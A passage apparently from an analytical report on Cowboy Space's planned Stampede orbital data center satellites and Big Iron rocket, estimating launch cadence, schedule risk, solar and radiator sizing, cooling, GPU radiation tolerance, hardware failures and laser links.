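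A longer satellite life of ten years would reduce the launches needed to 2,000 a year, though the chips would be very old by the end.

Cowboy Space wants to launch several times a day from sites it calls Trailheads, each with about four pads, according to Nexithon. The dawn-dusk orbit makes this harder because a launch site passes under it only twice a day, near 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. solar time. Often only one of these times is usable, because at the other the rocket would have to fly over populated land. Using slightly different orbits widens the window a little, but a Trailhead would still have to launch from its four pads within a short time of one another. Three Trailheads, with each pad launching once a day, would just cover the eleven launches.

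The fleet of first stages is a more manageable problem. As of 2025, SpaceX's shortest time between flights of the same Falcon 9 booster was about nine days. If every Big Iron booster matched that, Cowboy Space would need about a hundred of them, with 900 Clydesdale engines in total.

Reliability would matter more than for most rockets, because a failed launch also destroys a data center. If one flight in 200 failed, which would be an excellent record, Cowboy Space would lose twenty satellites a year. An operator normally stops flying after a failure to find the cause, and a two-week pause would mean about 150 missed launches, or less than one percent of the full constellation. The system could absorb that if failures were this rare and their causes were found this quickly.

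### Why the company does not buy launches

Bhatt says Cowboy Space wants its own rocket because there are too few rockets and they cost too much, according to AI Directory, a website that summarized his interview with TechCrunch. Other plans for orbital data centers depend on large rockets such as SpaceX's Starship and Blue Origin's New Glenn, which Cowboy Space expects to be in short supply for years. Bhatt also thinks most rocket companies will put their own payloads first, according to Universe Magazine. The SatNews headline *Cowboy Space Built a Rocket Because It Couldn’t Find One* (2026) sums up his position, although the company has not yet built the rocket.

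Events since May have strengthened this argument. According to Foust, SpaceX is phasing out Falcon 9, at first for shared flights and soon for all commercial missions, and many people expect Starship to fly mainly for SpaceX itself. New Glenn has not flown since an explosion on its pad in May, and Blue Origin has moved its return to early 2027. United Launch Alliance's Vulcan rocket failed in mid-November on its first mission in nine months. A company that wanted to buy even a hundred heavy launches a year would have trouble finding a seller.

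The argument is a weaker reason to believe Big Iron will succeed. New Glenn and Vulcan have struggled to reach regular service, even though the companies behind them have far more money and experience than Cowboy Space. The shortage could also ease before Big Iron is ready. SpaceNews noted that Starcloud, for instance, plans to use Starship. If Starship becomes available to outside customers, one launch could carry several satellites of this class.

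Cowboy Space also hopes to make money from the launch shortage. Its Big Iron Express service offers outside customers room for payloads that need up to a megawatt of power. "Launch capacity is at a premium right now, if available at all," Yaffe told Woodburn. The offer seems best suited to equipment that stays attached to the stage and draws on its solar wings, such as another company's computers. An operator with a finished satellite would have less use for it, because the satellite already has its own panels. In the early years, when launches are few, any launch sold to a customer would not add to Stampede. Yaffe acknowledged that government customers "want to see a completed rocket" first.

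### A first flight in 2028

The company announced its rocket plans in May 2026 and aims to fly by the end of 2028. Nexithon gives the month as December, which would be about two years and seven months after the announcement. Other medium and large rockets took much longer to get from announcement to first flight.

| Rocket | Announced or approved | First target | First flight | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
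| Falcon 9 | 2005 | 2007 | June 2010 | Under 5 years |
| Ariane 6 | 2014 | 2020 | July 2024 | Over 9 years |
| Vulcan | 2015 | 2019 | January 2024 | Over 8 years |
| New Glenn | 2016 | By 2020 | January 2025 | Over 8 years |
| Neutron | 2021 | 2024 | Not by August 2026 | Over 5 years so far |
| Big Iron | 2026 | Late 2028 | | 2.6 years planned |

The four rockets that have flown were three to five years late. Scientific American titled its report on one of them *Blue Origin’s New Glenn Rocket Finally Takes Flight*. Rocket Lab is an established launch company, but the window for its Neutron rocket to debut this year "is narrowing," according to an August headline listed beside Spaceflight Now's *NASA Administrator ‘extremely confident’ in Artemis 3 mission in 2027* (2026). Stoke Space, founded in 2019, raised another $1 billion this year and hopes to launch Nova for the first time in early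 2027, according to Dinner (2026), in *Stoke Space raises $1 billion for fully reusable rockets*. A delay of three to five years would put Big Iron's first flight between 2031 and 2033.

In October, Cowboy Space tested the combustion chamber of a Clydesdale engine at NASA's Stennis Space Center in Mississippi. A team of about 30 people built and tested the chamber in just 90 days, and Yaffe told Woodburn that the company is "almost a year ahead of schedule."

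Besides the combustion chamber, the Clydesdale engine needs turbopumps, which spin at very high speed to force propellant into the chamber and are usually among the hardest parts to get right. Yaffe's June slides list a full-mission-length firing of the engine for summer 2027. If that goes well, about a year and a half will remain to qualify the engine, build nine for the first flight, develop the upper stage and test both stages. Rocket Lab first fired Neutron's engine in August 2024, and two years later the rocket had still not flown. The engine that powers both Vulcan and New Glenn first flew more than six years after its first firing.

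It is hard to tell from the published dates what being a year ahead means. In May the company promised a launch before the end of 2028, and in October the target was still 2028. Perhaps the engine work is early but something else determines the launch date, or perhaps the company is keeping the extra months as a reserve, which it will probably need.

The launch site could easily be delayed. In June the company had not yet secured a pad, and its goals for the following twelve months included securing one and starting construction. It will also need space for test stands and a rocket factory. The plant in Kent that Boyle reported on may build the upper stage, since that is the spacecraft, but the company also needs somewhere to build the first stage.

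Like Cowboy Space, the satellite operator AST SpaceMobile hopes to fly its own rocket in 2028. On November 6 it announced the rocket, Blacklift, which is meant to carry up to 20 tonnes to low orbit. AST is buying its engines from the launch company Firefly Aerospace and plans to start from an existing pad in Virginia, while Cowboy Space is developing its own engine and still has to find a pad. AST has agreed to pay Firefly $1.3 billion, of which $800 million is for the right to make the engines itself, $250 million is for the engines of the first three rockets, and the rest is for engineering help. Cowboy Space has raised a total of a little over a quarter of that amount. Foust thinks that both companies "may be underestimating the task in front of them."

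In the June slides' disclosures, Cowboy Space calls rocket development "an inherently high-risk endeavor" and names engine tests, stage qualification and the launch site as possible causes of delay. Bhatt has said that a lot has to go right.

The first flight may not produce a working data center either. In May, SatNews reported that the first launch of the company's own rocket would carry a one-megawatt data center. That would require a new rocket to reach orbit on its first attempt and a 132-meter satellite to unfold from it, also for the first time. Other companies separate these risks. Vulcan and New Glenn first flew with payloads that their owners could accept losing, and a satellite maker can choose a rocket with a long flight record. Cowboy Space could fly dummy weights instead of GPUs on the first launch, which would protect the chips but postpone the first megawatt to a later launch.

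## Power and cooling for one megawatt in orbit

A Stampede satellite would run its computers on solar power and radiate nearly all of that energy as heat, since its laser links carry away very little. It therefore needs solar cells and radiators large enough to handle its full power, and both have to fit on a vehicle of 20 to 25 tonnes. Cowboy Space has published few details of either system, but basic physics is enough for a rough estimate of both.

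### Solar wings with room to spare

Sunlight above the atmosphere carries about 1,361 watts per square meter. Solar cells that convert 30 percent of it into electricity would need 2,450 square meters to produce one megawatt, or 2,940 at 25 percent.

A working satellite also needs power for its pumps, power converters, steering and communications. In *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), Turyshev, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, allows a quarter extra for these, so one megawatt of computing takes 1.25 megawatts in total. Wiring and conversion then lose perhaps 8 percent of the power from the solar cells, radiation and wear might reduce the cells' output by 15 percent by the end of their life, and gaps between cells and imperfect pointing could take another 10 percent. Together, the extra load and these losses increase the required solar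 array area by a factor of nearly 1.8.

| Cell efficiency | Area for 1 MW, no losses | Estimated area with losses | Share of the 132 m by 73 m outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,450 m² | 4,350 m² | 45% |
| 25% | 2,940 m² | 5,220 m² | 54% |
| 20% | 3,670 m² | 6,530 m² | 68% |
| 15% | 4,900 m² | 8,700 m² | 90% |

Turyshev (2026), an earlier paper in *Orbital Data Centers*, gives an area of 5,640 square meters for a one-megawatt satellite in a sunny low orbit, near the middle of this range. The outline Cowboy Space showed in October covers about 9,600 square meters. If each 60-meter wing is the full 73 meters wide, the wings alone cover 8,760 square meters, enough even for cells that are 15 percent efficient. The published dimensions are therefore plausible, and would let the company use cheaper cells than the most efficient ones made for spacecraft.

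In June, Yaffe told the FCC that the company was still completing its selection of solar cells and designing the equipment to deploy them. The company had bought machinery that can make more than 10 megawatts of cells, presumably per year, and had signed a research agreement on manufacturing methods with the National Renewable Energy Laboratory. On the assumptions above, each satellite needs about 1.6 megawatts of cells when new, so 10 megawatts would equip six satellites a year, enough for the first flights. Replacing 4,000 satellites a year would take 6.4 gigawatts of cells, 640 times as much. The world's factories make several hundred gigawatts of ordinary silicon cells a year but only a tiny amount of the high-efficiency kind, so at full scale the company would almost certainly have to use silicon or something equally easy to mass-produce.

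### Up to nineteen minutes of darkness

Yaffe's slides promise "near-continuous" sunlight. Over a whole year that is fair, but the interruptions all come in one season. Their length follows from the standard formula for a circular orbit, which Turyshev also uses:

t = (T/π) · arccos( √(1 − (R/r)²) / cos β )

T is the time for one orbit, R is the Earth's radius, r is the satellite's distance from the Earth's center, and β is the angle between the Sun's direction and the plane of the orbit. If β were 90 degrees, the satellite would never enter the Earth's shadow. The tilt of the Earth's axis reduces β by up to 23.4 degrees. The orbit also misses the poles by eight or nine degrees, and around one of the solstices this adds to the axial tilt, lowering β to about 58 degrees at an altitude of 700 kilometers and 57 at 1,000.

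The table covers the worst single orbit of the year. The battery figures assume that the satellite keeps drawing its full 1.25 megawatts in the dark. They also assume that the batteries still store 75 to 150 usable watt-hours per kilogram at the end of their life, which is the range Turyshev uses.

| Altitude | Longest eclipse | Share of the lap | Energy needed | Estimated battery mass | Computing lost per year without batteries |
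|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 km | 18.8 min | 19% | 390 kWh | 2.6–5.2 t | 3.4% |
| 850 km | 16.0 min | 16% | 330 kWh | 2.2–4.4 t | 2.3% |
| 1,000 km | 13.0 min | 12% | 270 kWh | 1.8–3.6 t | 1.5% |

The 20,000 satellites will not all share the same ideal orbit. At an altitude of 700 kilometers, shifting an orbit half an hour of solar time from the ideal lengthens the satellite's longest eclipse by about a minute.

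Philip Johnston, who runs the rival company Starcloud, says "We don't need batteries" in McKinsey's *The case for data centers in space*. The table suggests that this is nearly right if the computers can stop when the satellite is in shadow. At 700 kilometers, batteries that kept everything running at full power would take up between a tenth and a quarter of the satellite's mass to save 3.4 percent of a year's computing. To recharge them in the sunlit part of each orbit, the solar wings would need to produce about 26 percent more power than the satellite consumes. It makes far more sense to switch the chips off in shadow and carry a small battery for the pumps, the steering and the computers' memory. If those need a tenth of full power, the battery weighs 300 to 500 kilograms.

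But the 3.4 percent is an average over a year in which the satellite spends about nine months without any eclipse. In the worst weeks, customers would lose 19 percent of their computing time, in pauses that come every 99 minutes. A program that trains an AI model can save its state and wait, but one that runs on several satellites at once has to stop whenever any of them is in eclipse. The chips would also cool and reheat about 1,200 times a year, which fatigues solder joints.

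The company could reduce the share of satellites in eclipse at once by splitting the constellation equally between two groups. Satellites that cross the equator northward at 6 p.m. have their eclipses around the June solstice, and those that do so at 6 a.m. have theirs around the December solstice. With this split, no more than a tenth of the satellites would be in Earth's shadow at any moment. But the two groups would circle the Earth in nearly opposite directions, which would make collisions harder to avoid.

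### Cold space, slow cooling

Forrester (2026), in *Cowboy Space wants 20,000 satellites for Stampede*, paraphrases the application as planning to "tap the freezing cold of space." This is true in a limited sense. A radiator facing deep space gets almost no heat back from it. But with no air or water to help, the radiator has to shed all its heat as infrared light, and the rate at which a surface can do so is

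P/A = ε · σ · T⁴

P/A is the power per unit area, and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity ε measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect emitter, and 0.9 is typical of a good radiator coating. T is the temperature in kelvins, which is degrees Celsius plus 273.

| Radiator temperature | Heat shed | Surface for 1 MW | Surface for 1.25 MW |
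|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27 °C) | 413 W/m² | 2,420 m² | 3,020 m² |
| 330 K (57 °C) | 605 W/m² | 1,650 m² | 2,070 m² |
| 350 K (77 °C) | 766 W/m² | 1,310 m² | 1,630 m² |
| 400 K (127 °C) | 1,306 W/m² | 770 m² | 960 m² |

The heat a radiator gives off rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so a slightly hotter radiator can be much smaller. Turyshev calculates that going from 350 to 385 kelvins cuts the area by almost a third. The chips limit how hot the radiator can run, because heat flows only from hot to cold. A chip has to be warmer than its cold plate, the cold plate warmer than the coolant, and the coolant warmer than the radiator, with several degrees lost at every step. Hotter chips also leak more current and wear out sooner. Nvidia designed its Vera Rubin racks for cooling water that arrives at up to 45 °C (318 kelvins) and leaves warmer. A radiator averaging about 330 kelvins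 is therefore near what standard hardware allows, and 350 would probably require the company to run the chips hotter than they run on the ground.

These figures are for ideal surfaces that absorb nothing. The Earth gives off about 240 watts of infrared per square meter. At 850 kilometers, a radiator facing straight down would absorb roughly 170 watts of this per square meter, and one edge-on to the Earth about 45. In direct sunlight, even a white surface that absorbs only a fifth of the light gains 270 watts per square meter, nearly half of what it radiates at 330 kelvins. Radiators therefore work best edge-on to the Sun or in the shade of the solar wings. To shed its 1.25 megawatts at 330 kelvins, the satellite needs about 2,200 square meters of radiating surface if the panels are edge-on to the Earth, or about 2,900 if they face it. Turyshev's worked example comes to 2,500 square meters.

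### Why the rocket's skin is too small

Published descriptions of Big Iron, including Woodburn's, do not give the length of the upper stage whose skin is to serve as the radiator, but a range of sizes is enough to test the idea. The table includes a stage about 4.5 meters in diameter, a figure inferred from the rocket's height and probable weight, and a much wider one for comparison. The figures are for a cylinder that radiates heat from its whole surface and absorbs no sunlight, both of which are assumptions that favor the design.

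| Stage | Estimated skin area | Heat shed at 330 K | Skin temperature needed for 1 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 m wide, 12 m long | 170 m² | 100 kW | 310 °C |
| 4.5 m wide, 20 m long | 280 m² | 170 kW | 240 °C |
| 4.5 m wide, 30 m long | 420 m² | 260 kW | 190 °C |
| 7 m wide, 30 m long | 660 m² | 400 kW | 142 °C |
| 4.5 m wide, 86 m long (the entire rocket) | 1,220 m² | 740 kW | 83 °C |

None of the stages comes close to shedding one megawatt at 330 kelvins. Even the skin of the entire rocket, including the first stage, would shed only three quarters of a megawatt at that temperature. Running the skin hotter doesn't help, because neither the chips nor the ammonia coolant could tolerate the temperatures in the last column for any realistic stage. Ammonia cannot be liquid above 132 °C at any pressure.

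Stampede therefore needs large radiator panels in addition to its skin. The company may well plan to use them, since Yaffe's June drawing of the satellite has a separate label for radiators, next to the one for the solar wings. A flat panel radiates from both faces, so each square meter of panel provides two square meters of radiating surface. If the skin of a 20-meter stage sheds 170 kilowatts, the panels have to shed the other 1,080. That takes about 890 square meters of panel at 330 kelvins, not counting heat absorbed from Earth. Two panels, each 60 meters long and 7.5 meters wide, would provide that area and still be much smaller than the solar wings.

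The radiators could also be built into the shaded backs of the solar wings, as *Revolutionizing Wireless Communications with Space Data Centers* (2026) suggests. Spread over the 5,640 square meters of wing in Turyshev's example, the satellite's waste heat would add about 220 watts per square meter and warm the cells by about 18 degrees, reducing the output of silicon cells by several percent. The main difficulty is carrying the heat through flexible pipes that must run the length of a 60-meter wing and survive being folded for launch.

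The double use of the skin therefore saves only a little mass. A radiator that sheds 170 kilowatts would weigh between half a tonne and a tonne if Cowboy Space can match the lightweight designs now under discussion, and the company avoids launching roughly that much. Yaffe's remark to Woodburn about paying for the same metal twice applies much less at one megawatt, because it concerned a small satellite, whose body has more surface for each watt it has to shed.

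### Ammonia loops and the space station

In Stampede's cooling loop, a pump would send liquid ammonia through cold plates, which are metal blocks with internal channels that sit against the chips. The ammonia would absorb heat there, release it while flowing through tubes in the skin and the panels, and return to the cold plates. Ammonia freezes at −78 °C, so it stays liquid in a radiator that cools during an eclipse, when water might freeze and burst the tubes.

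If the ammonia stays liquid and warms by 15 degrees on each pass, removing 1.25 megawatts of heat takes about 17 kilograms of it every second. Letting it boil at the chips and condense in the radiator would cut the flow to little more than a kilogram a second, because evaporation absorbs so much heat, but engineers would then have to control a mixture of liquid and vapor in weightlessness. To keep ammonia from boiling, the loop has to hold about 24 times atmospheric pressure at 330 kelvins and nearly 40 times at 350. The higher pressure requires thicker tubes, which would add back part of the mass that a hotter radiator saves.

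The International Space Station is the best comparison among working hardware. Its main external cooling system has two ammonia loops and six radiators, each about 23 meters long and 3.4 meters wide, and can shed about 70 kilowatts. A Stampede satellite would have to shed eighteen times as much. With the same radiators, it would need about 8,500 square meters of panel, roughly the area of its solar wings. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* estimates that radiators of the station's era shed about 13 watts per kilogram, which implies a 96-tonne cooling system, four times the planned mass of the whole satellite.

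The comparison makes cooling Stampede look harder than it should, because the station's system has to keep a crew comfortable and sensitive equipment cool. Its radiators run at only a few degrees above freezing, and a surface at 330 kelvins radiates nearly twice as much heat as the same surface at 280. NASA also built them to last for decades and had little need to make them light.

The comparison with the station makes Stampede's cooling look easier than it would be, because a Stampede satellite would have no crew to make repairs and its chips would heat up faster than anything on the station. When a station pump failed in 2010, half of the external cooling shut down, and astronauts needed three spacewalks to replace the pump. Another pump unit malfunctioned in 2013, and two more spacewalks followed. Turyshev calculates that a 25-kilogram computer module drawing 5 kilowatts would warm by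 0.4 degrees a second if it lost its coolant, using up a 25-degree safety margin in about a minute. Electronics would therefore have to cut the power within seconds, well before anyone could move the computing work elsewhere.

A leak would most likely come from a puncture. Small debris and meteoroids will hit the thousands of square meters of thin radiator over five years, and in a single large loop one hole could drain the coolant and end the mission. Turyshev proposes dividing the radiator into sections that valves can close off. The satellite would then lose only some of its cooling and computing if a section were punctured, but the extra valves, pumps and tubes add weight.

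### Can the cooling be light enough?

Space has plenty of room, so a satellite can have a radiator as large as a soccer field if the radiator is light, folds up for launch and doesn't leak. IBM notes in an overview of orbital data centers that in many designs the cooling system is as large as the computing hardware or larger. Popular criticism often goes no further than the size of the radiators, but the solar panels are also large, and few people consider those impossible.

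The serious objection is that Cowboy Space's satellite would have to be lighter than the power and cooling equipment alone in Turyshev's one-megawatt base case. In that example, the solar arrays, batteries and radiators weigh 29.4 tonnes, and the rest of the spacecraft brings the total to between 34 and 59 tonnes. Cowboy Space has specified 20 to 25 tonnes for everything, including the rocket stage.

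Forethought, a research organization, makes the best case that radiators could be much lighter. It argues that carbon-fiber panels with selective coatings could shed 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, counting the whole system, or 13 to 28 times as much as the station's radiators. Cooling for 1.25 megawatts would then weigh 3.5 to 7.4 tonnes. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) presents a preliminary design that cools each 2-kilowatt computer with a water loop and a 5-kilogram radiator of 2 by 3 meters, while the electronics stay at about 80 °C. Its figure is similar, at 400 watts per kilogram, but covers only the radiator. Forethought acknowledges that nobody has deployed radiators this light at the scale a data center needs, although the material has conducted heat well enough in prototype panels.

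*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes a more radical design that needs no pumps. It spreads the chips across the solar array, so each panel generates its own power, uses it and radiates the heat from its own surfaces. Thousands of these panels in a long row would form a 16-megawatt satellite. A dark plate that faces the Sun at the Earth's distance and radiates from both sides settles at about 58 °C, whether or not some of the energy passes through a chip first. Chips can operate at that temperature. The heat only has to travel from the chip to the edges of its panel, through a flat sealed chamber in which a liquid evaporates and condenses. The chamber's efficiency limits how large a panel can be.

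Stampede would instead use a rocket's upper stage as the data center, with the computers concentrated in the stage's body. Keeping the chips close together helps when they work on one model, but it requires a powerful coolant loop and separate radiators.

Supporters also claim that cooling takes less energy in orbit. *Revolutionizing Wireless Communications with Space Data Centers* cites an estimate that cooling accounts for 58 percent of the energy used in data centers on the ground. This looks far too high for a modern data center, because it would mean that the building draws at least 2.4 times as much power as its computers, while the most efficient operators report about 1.1 times. Turyshev allows 1.25 times for a satellite, so orbit may offer no saving.

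Whether Stampede can work at its stated mass depends on how many of its parts are at the light end of their estimated ranges. In the estimate below, the solar wings produce either 165 watts per kilogram, the top of Turyshev's range for spacecraft arrays, or 100. The radiators are at either end of Forethought's range. The batteries support either a tenth of the load or all of it at 700 kilometers. The computers weigh as much as Turyshev's modules, 20 to 35 kilograms per 5 kilowatts.

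| Part | Light case | Heavier case |
|---|---|---|
| Solar wings | 9.7 t | 16.0 t |
| Radiators | 3.5 t | 7.4 t |
| Batteries | 0.3 t | 5.2 t |
| Computers | 4.0 t | 7.0 t |
| Empty rocket stage | 5.0 t | 10.0 t |
| Total | 22.5 t | 45.6 t |

The light case fits within the 20 to 25 tonnes, so the specification does not contradict any law of physics. But it uses the most favorable figure for every item and leaves out the laser terminals and any shielding. Using the heavier figure for the wings alone raises the total to almost 29 tonnes. If the 15 tonnes quoted for Big Iron in October is meant to cover everything that reaches orbit, even the light case is much too heavy.

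Cowboy Space could lower the power of each satellite. A half-megawatt satellite would need half the wings and half the radiators, and would still be far more powerful than anything the company's competitors have flown. But the company would need twice as many launches for the same amount of computing. Reason-2, the GPU test satellite planned for 2027, is too small to test a megawatt cooling system. Unless the company adds another mission, the full-size radiators will first operate in space on a Big Iron upper stage.

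## Chips, radiation and laser links

Yaffe's June figure was 792 GPUs for a Stampede satellite, but the five Vera Rubin racks in the October account would normally hold 360. Nvidia's power figures fit the October account much better.

### Five racks make a megawatt

Nvidia's power planning guide rates a Vera Rubin rack at 227 kilowatts on the highest setting. Hashrate Index gives about 190 kilowatts for the setting that does the most work per watt. Both figures cover the whole rack, including its 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs, memory and switches. That is 2.6 to 3.2 kilowatts per GPU, more than twice the 1.26 kilowatts implied by the June slides. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*, the rating of a Rubin GPU alone has risen from 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, which is also above the slides' figure.

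| What the satellite holds | Complete GPUs | Highest setting | Efficient setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five racks (October) | 360 | 1.14 MW | 0.95 MW |
| Eleven racks (June, taken literally) | 792 | 2.50 MW | 2.09 MW |
| 792 chips, two to a GPU | 396 | 1.25 MW | 1.05 MW |

The last row may explain the June number. Nvidia for a time counted the two chips in each Rubin GPU separately and called this rack the NVL144 instead of the NVL72. If Cowboy Space counted the same way, its 792 chips were 396 GPUs, or five and a half racks, and October's five racks are only a small reduction. The company may instead have started from an older machine, such as Nvidia's H100 server, which draws up to 10.2 kilowatts for eight GPUs. That is 1.28 kilowatts each, close to the power per chip that the June number implies. In either case, a customer should expect about 360 complete Rubin GPUs per megawatt, not 792.

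Five racks are still a tight fit. They draw more than one megawatt on the highest setting, and on the efficient one they leave only 50 kilowatts for storage and the network between racks. Data center builders on the ground leave far more power for equipment outside the racks. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* puts 1,152 GPUs in a 5-megawatt site, where the racks draw at most 3.6 megawatts. At that ratio, a satellite with 1.25 megawatts in total would hold 288 GPUs, or four racks.

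### A small module and a lighter rack

In August, SatNews wrote that the satellites would carry their GPUs on Nvidia's Space-1 Vera Rubin module, which is a different product from the racks. Nvidia (2026) announced Space-1 in March for spacecraft with little room and power, but gave no delivery date. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes it as a modified version of an accelerator that pairs one processor with two Rubin GPUs. Cowboy Space told SpaceNews in May that it would use Space-1 modules on its first small data center satellite, planned for early 2027. The company therefore seems to plan to use the module on the test mission and the racks on Stampede.

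A standard rack weighs about 4,000 pounds (1.8 tonnes), so five weigh nine tonnes. Even a generous mass budget for the satellite leaves only four to seven tonnes for computers. On December 1, Nvidia presented a lighter rack, Kyber Galaxy. It has the same 72 GPUs in about a third of the space and weighs half a tonne, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). Nvidia has hardened it against radiation and chosen materials that give off little gas in a vacuum. Five would weigh 2.5 tonnes and fit within the budget, though the half-tonne figure may leave out the cooling equipment. Nvidia has not disclosed how much power the rack draws.

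Nvidia built Kyber Galaxy with SpaceX, which plans to fly it on the satellites of Starmind, its orbital data center system. Nvidia has named no other customer. If Nvidia sells the rack more widely, Cowboy Space could avoid much of its work on radiation. It would also lose some of what sets it apart, since competitors could buy the same computer. Cowboy Space would still be responsible for the spacecraft, solar arrays, cooling and communications, because Nvidia supplies only the computing system.

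### What radiation does to a chip

The Earth's magnetic field traps fast protons and electrons in two belts. The inner belt comes closest to the surface over the South Atlantic, and a satellite at 700 to 1,000 kilometers flies through its lower edge several times a day. Near the poles, the satellite has less magnetic protection from cosmic rays and from protons the Sun throws out during storms. Stampede's orbits cross both the South Atlantic region and the polar regions.

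A particle that passes through a chip leaves a trail of electric charge. If the trail crosses a memory cell, it can change a 0 to a 1, which engineers call a bit flip or single-event upset. The stored number is then wrong, but the chip is unharmed. Latch-up is more dangerous because the particle switches on an unintended path between the power supply and ground, and current surges through it until something cuts the power or the chip burns out. Over the years, charge also builds up in a chip's insulating layers, making its transistors leak more current and eventually stop switching properly.

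Shielding helps most against the slow damage. Ten millimeters of aluminum stops protons with energies up to about 50 million electronvolts, but the belt also contains protons several times as energetic, and cosmic rays go straight through. Big Iron's skin is stainless steel. A steel wall 3.4 millimeters thick has the same mass per square meter as 10 millimeters of aluminum and would stop roughly as much. The rocket needs a steel skin anyway, so computers inside it would get some of their shielding without extra mass.

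Error correction deals with most bit flips. Memory usually stores eight check bits with every 64 bits of data, enough to repair one wrong bit and detect two. This does not cover calculations that go wrong inside the processor. Software can catch those errors by running important steps twice, which takes more computing time. A circuit protects against latch-up by monitoring the current and switching the chip off and on again before it overheats.

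### Tests in a proton beam and in orbit

In a November 2025 paper on Project Suncatcher, its study of AI computing in orbit, Google reported radiation tests of its TPU, the AI chip it designs for its data centers. Researchers put the chip in a beam of 67-million-electronvolt protons and ran programs on it as the dose rose. They expected a shielded chip orbiting at 650 kilometers to absorb about 750 rads (a unit of radiation dose) in five years. The memory first behaved irregularly at 2,000 rads. No chip failed permanently from accumulated dose, even at 15,000 rads, the highest dose tested.

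This result is encouraging for flying ordinary AI chips, but Stampede would orbit higher, and the number of trapped protons rises steeply between 650 and 1,000 kilometers. The memory had a safety margin of 2.7, so if the dose at the upper end of Stampede's range is three times Google's figure, the memory would start to malfunction before the five years are over. The company could add shielding or stay near 700 kilometers.

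Google also estimated that radiation would spoil about one in ten million inferences on a chip running one inference a second, or one failure per chip every four months. (An inference is a single use of a trained model, such as answering a question.) A Rubin GPU has nine times as much memory as Google's chip, and memory was the most sensitive part. If failures rise in proportion to memory, 360 GPUs would have about 28 a day, or one every 50 minutes, even at Google's lower altitude. These numbers are rough because Nvidia's memory is a newer type with its own error correction.

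Cowboy Space has also tested GPUs in-house under conditions like those in orbit, according to Yaffe's slides, which include a picture of a computer in a particle beam but give no doses or error counts. In June, the company was talking to chip makers about further radiation hardening.

Flights so far have mainly shown that GPUs can work in space. A Hewlett Packard Enterprise computer took an Nvidia GPU to the International Space Station in 2021, although Bisnow's *Nvidia Launches Line Of Processors For AI Data Centers In Space* calls the H100 that went up in November 2025 the chipmaker's only earlier launch. That H100 flew on Starcloud's first satellite, and within weeks Starcloud had used it to run Google's Gemma language model and to train a very small one on the works of Shakespeare. The satellite flew at about 325 kilometers, well below the most intense part of the radiation belt, and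 one GPU running for some months is little evidence of how often hundreds will fail over five years.

An earlier Hewlett Packard Enterprise machine, made of ordinary servers, spent nearly two years on the International Space Station, starting in 2017. It kept computing, but nine of its 20 solid-state drives failed, so a satellite needs spare storage as well as spare GPUs.

### Nobody to change a part

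On the ground, a technician can replace a tray of Vera Rubin processors in about five minutes, according to Hashrate Index. Nobody can do this on a Stampede satellite, so every permanent failure reduces the satellite's capacity for the rest of its life. Estimated annual failure rates for GPUs on the ground range from a few percent to about 9 percent for chips that train large models around the clock. The table applies such rates to five racks over the satellite's planned five-year life.

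| GPUs failing each year | Still working after five years | Average capacity over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 325 of 360 | 95% |
| 5% | 279 of 360 | 88% |
| 9% | 225 of 360 | 80% |

A business can plan for this loss, but failures of shared parts are worse. Each tray holds four GPUs, so a fault in its power converter disables all four, and a broken switch can slow an entire rack. The designers can install a second converter or switch, and software can route work around dead chips. However, spares have to be on board at launch, and they use mass that could otherwise go to working computers.

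### Aiming a laser from a flexible satellite

Other operators have shown that laser links like those Stampede would depend on can work. SpaceX's Starlink satellites routinely exchange data by laser at about 100 gigabits a second per link. In 2023, NASA's TBIRD, a terminal on a satellite not much larger than a shoebox, sent 4.8 terabytes to a telescope in California in a single pass, at 200 gigabits a second. Google has reached 800 gigabits a second in each direction with one pair of transceivers in a laboratory.

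The beam is fast because it is narrow, and for the same reason it is hard to aim. Its angle of spread, from the center to the edge, is

θ ≈ 1.22 · λ / D

where λ is the wavelength of the light and D the width of the telescope. Yaffe's slides mention telescopes of 100 and 200 millimeters. With the smaller one and the infrared light common in communications (1,550 nanometers), the beam is still only about 38 meters wide after 1,000 kilometers. Light needs 3.3 milliseconds for that distance, in which time a satellite moves 25 meters, so a ground station has to aim ahead of the spot where it sees the satellite. The application's standard form allows the radio antennas a pointing error of 0.1 degrees, as New Space Economy reports. An error that large would move the laser beam by 1,700 meters.

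A laser terminal also needs "high stability of the platform," says Walter Ballheimer, who runs the satellite maker Reflex, in Payload's *Reflex Aerospace To Fly New Optical Comms System*. Stampede would have 60-meter wings that flex and coolant pumps that vibrate. If the satellite's body tilts by ten millionths of a radian, the tip of a rigid wing moves only 0.6 millimeters, but the beam lands ten meters off target at a distance of 1,000 kilometers. Fast steering mirrors inside the terminal correct such errors, and thousands of Starlink satellites use them every day, but nobody has yet tried this on a satellite 132 meters long.

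### Clouds, and a ring that passes twice a day

Clouds block the infrared light. ISS Tracker's *Overview Energy demonstrates technologies for space solar power* describes the same problem for a company that wants to beam power to the ground. The company's solution is a network of receivers in different places. If ten sites are each cloudy half the time and their weather is unrelated, all ten will be cloudy at once only about 0.1 percent of the time.

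A satellite can use only the ground stations it can see. If a station needs the satellite to be at least 20 degrees above the horizon, a satellite at 850 kilometers must be over a point within about 1,560 kilometers of the station, and a pass lasts eight minutes at most. At TBIRD's rate, five minutes of transmission would bring down 7.5 terabytes. That is plenty for a single satellite that can store its results until the sky is clear, but a satellite running a service that has to answer at any moment would also have to pass its data to others by laser. The links that Cowboy Space proposes to other companies' constellations could help.

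The dawn-dusk orbit limits contact with ground stations, because most pass under the ring of satellites only in the morning and evening. A station at 40 degrees latitude, such as one near Madrid or Denver, would have satellites in view for a total of about five hours a day. Only stations near the poles would have some in view around the clock. At any moment, about a quarter of the stations in a worldwide network would be within reach of the ring.

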